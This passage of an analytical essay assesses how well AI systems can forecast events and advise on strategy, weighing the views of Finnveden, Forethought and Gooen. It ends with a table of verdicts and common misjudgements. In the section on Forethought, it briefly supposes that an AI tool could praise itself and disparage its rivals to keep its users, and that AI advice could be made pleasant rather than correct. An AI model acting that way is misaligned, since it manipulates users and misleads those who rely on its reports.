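For events one to twelve months away, he expects too few results for that kind of learning. Developers could still try different strategies in different systems, see which ones forecast best, and teach models to use those.

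For events more than a year away, he expects developers to have no results to train on, so they would have to rely on human feedback. They could use the medium-range forecasts to learn what feedback to give. For example, if arguments from analogy did badly over six months, human trainers would mark them down in a ten-year forecast.

A developer who works on a forecaster for five years gets about 1,800 rounds of feedback on next-day questions, ten on six-month questions and one on five-year questions. Asking hundreds of five-year questions at once only partly makes up for this, because they all cover the same five years, and a war or a financial crisis would upset many of the forecasts together.

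AI forecasters will answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system answered 7% and gave sensible reasons, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds.

Suppose a rival system had put the chance of the rate halving at 20%, and the rate doesn't halve. The first system gave that outcome a 93% chance and the rival gave it 80%, so it is only 1.16 times as likely under the first forecast (0.93 ÷ 0.80). Even in 2041, a buyer would hardly know which system to trust.

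Developers would like to test models on past events instead of waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. Finnveden suggests training a model only on data at least 3, 30 or possibly 300 years old and asking it to forecast what came next. This would be a real test of long-range forecasting, but there may not be enough old text to train a good model. Later information can also easily leak into the data, for instance if a news site has updated an old article.

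Telling an existing model to ignore what it knows is no substitute. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in forecasting scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know what had happened.

Even accurate forecasts may not find many buyers. People have known for years how to make better forecasts, but few organisations use these methods. Finnveden guesses that the methods are useful but don't give outsiders enough of an advantage to beat people with experience in a profession, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers are used to scoring their systems and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that organisations will have strong reasons to switch.

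That is plausible, and the hedge funds are evidence for it, since they can tell quickly whether a forecast made them money. Other customers may need more help. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

Forecasts for five or more years ahead are already available, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. No direct test of a 2026 system at that range can finish before 2031. There is perhaps a 30% chance that somebody will demonstrate such accuracy indirectly by the end of 2030. The most persuasive evidence would be a model trained only on data through 1995 that forecast the next decade much better than simple extrapolation.

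### Advice on strategy and social change

A ministry that asks how a new technology will affect jobs usually also wants to know what to do about it. Its policy may take ten years to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. There are also few similar cases to learn from, an objection Dai raised to Shah.

The advice could be valuable, though perhaps less so than it sounds. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for estimating uncertain quantities, writes that conventional wisdom is often fairly good, and that leaders who make bad decisions have often ignored someone who recommended the right one. He suggests that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%.

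For a company that earns $1 billion a year, a 0.5% gain is worth $5 million, which would pay for a great deal of advice. But the company would struggle to notice the gain, so an adviser that added nothing could keep its clients for a very long time. If the company's profits normally vary by about 10% a year for other reasons, a researcher would need about 1,540 independent yearly results, or (1.96 × 10 ÷ 0.5)², to distinguish an average gain of 0.5% from chance.

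The available methods can do only part of the job. Advice requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if somebody takes a certain action. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute expect the systems to improve gradually and are preparing a better test.

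Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the person who asked for it. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is bad, a Democratic win will predict a bad economy even if Democratic policies help. An AI system could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. It could feasibly cover all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which would be too many for a human team.

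Nobody has established how well that works. The institute is studying it in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and replay after changing a single decision. This lets them compare the forecasts with what each decision causes, which is impossible with history.

Forecasters have a discouraging record on AI, the technology whose effects many people most want to foresee. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

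One could count these related errors as a single mistake about the speed of AI, but its likely cause still matters. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a technology is changing how often it happens.

### Three views of how the advice could improve

Finnveden, Forethought and Gooen all expect AI to become much better at this kind of reasoning. They differ over what is holding it back.

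Finnveden expects companies to improve many reasoning abilities for commercial reasons, for example by building AI agents that can work on longer tasks. He therefore advises funders to avoid work that industry already has strong incentives to do or that extra computing power will solve by default. Two projects he favours are software that writes and marks huge numbers of forecasting questions, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth when answers are hard to check.

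This advice does well on the four checks. It directs money to work that a company can't easily profit from, and it addresses the lack of feedback. But it depends on lessons from six-month forecasts also holding over ten years, which would take ten years to test directly.

Finnveden also notes that building technology is less political than trying to understand society, is easier to split into parts, and usually gives quicker feedback. This supports Dai's worry that warnings about disruptive technologies will come too late.

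Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the main obstacle to building tools that help people find the truth is changing. Two years earlier, these tools were limited mostly by the quality of AI models. Now many useful tools could run on existing models, but nobody has put in the work to build them. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. The remaining obstacles will be computing power, getting people to adopt and trust the right tools, and finding a way to measure whether a tool is any good.

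This is convincing for research reviews, because a developer can compare each answer with a paper. But even a thousand automated researchers can't improve a strategic adviser until they have a way to measure which advice is better. Without one, they may just make the advice more pleasant to read. Forethought recognises this danger in conceptual research, where people easily mistake a satisfying explanation for a correct one.

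One of its suggestions is to start collecting human judgements about wise decisions now, because AI can't speed up that work much. This would help, but a model trained on those judgements would learn what people consider wise, and people have often been wrong about new technologies.

Forethought is also right to worry about trust. An early, mediocre tool could win many users, then praise itself and disparage its rivals, so that people would keep using it after a better one appeared. Among other remedies, Forethought suggests that organisations without a commercial stake test the tools and publish the results, which would cost less than building rival tools. But this requires a way to measure how good the answers are, so it would work sooner for forecasts than for strategic advice.

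Gooen is more optimistic about the method. He argues that the most trusted commentators and forecasters work mainly from public information, which an AI system can also read. He also points out that AI has improved at parts of programming that are hard to score, such as writing simple code that other people can maintain. That is good evidence against the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. But programmers find out fairly soon if code is hard to maintain, while a government may never learn whether another policy would have worked better.

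Gooen would test an AI system's strategic judgement by asking it to predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, having it play strategy games such as Civilization 5, and scoring its forecasts. He would also check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors. These tests would expose many bad advisers. But an adviser could predict the experts' conclusions correctly by sharing their mistakes, and winning a game with fixed rules is only weak evidence that it can foresee how an invention will change society.

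Gooen replies that human strategists are just as hard to test. He is right, and a client who already pays a consultant with no measured record risks little by trying an AI system with none. AI advice will therefore probably sell, and it may well be better than much of the human advice it replaces, but that doesn't mean it will be right about an unfamiliar technology. Gooen expects the first versions to be mediocre, and thinks that developing the ability and earning institutions' trust might take about three years even if AI advances rapidly.

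All three positions depend on how well skill at questions with known outcomes carries over to questions without known outcomes. Finnveden wants to test this, Gooen expects it to carry over well enough to be useful, and Forethought thinks this varies by subject.

AI systems can already help a ministry list its options and find weak points in a plan. It is harder to supply a service that has been shown to foresee the main social effects of an unfamiliar technology in time to act on them. The chance that such a service will exist by the end of 2030 is about 15%. That estimate would rise considerably if AI systems made dated, specific predictions about several unrelated technologies that proved clearly better than those of experts and simple extrapolation.

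### The verdicts and the commonest misjudgements

| | Research reviews | Forecasts | Advice on strategy and social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Saves hours of work, and subscriptions already sell | High for traders, while other buyers adopt slowly | Possibly large, but hard for the buyer to notice |
| Available method | Yes, though searches can miss papers | Yes within a year, unproven at five years or more | Only for parts of the job |
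| What money could add | Access to papers and longer searches | More practice on short questions, but no shorter wait for long ones | Little, until somebody can tell good advice from bad |
| Verification | Quick for errors, difficult for omissions | When the event happens, over many questions | Slow, and often impossible |
| Verdict and confidence | Useful service exists: 95% | Matches top humans within a year: 90%. Proven at five years or more by the end of 2030: 30% | Proven by the end of 2030: 15% |

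People often misjudge such services by using evidence about one check to answer another. Most often, they mistake demand for feasibility. If a thousand companies said in a survey that they would pay for a reliable ten-year forecast, that would be good evidence of its value, but they would say the same even if nobody could make one.

Others mistake current failure for impossibility. Telling the Future argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and that they might be the wrong tool. A year later, its writer judged them close to human performance. The 2025 claim was probably true when it appeared, but anyone who treated it as permanent would have been wrong within a year.

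Strong sales don't show that a service is accurate, but it's easy to treat them as evidence because sales figures are much easier to find. Gooen remarks that the most popular commentators are arguably much better at marketing than at research. A buyer should ask a forecasting company for all its past forecasts and their scores rather than a list of satisfied customers.

People can also easily overlook the date by which they need the answer. Suppose a city must decide in 2028 whether to expand a college that trains translators. A forecaster whose ten-year record won't be complete until 2036 can't help with that decision. The city would do better to rent a building for a few years and see how many students find work.
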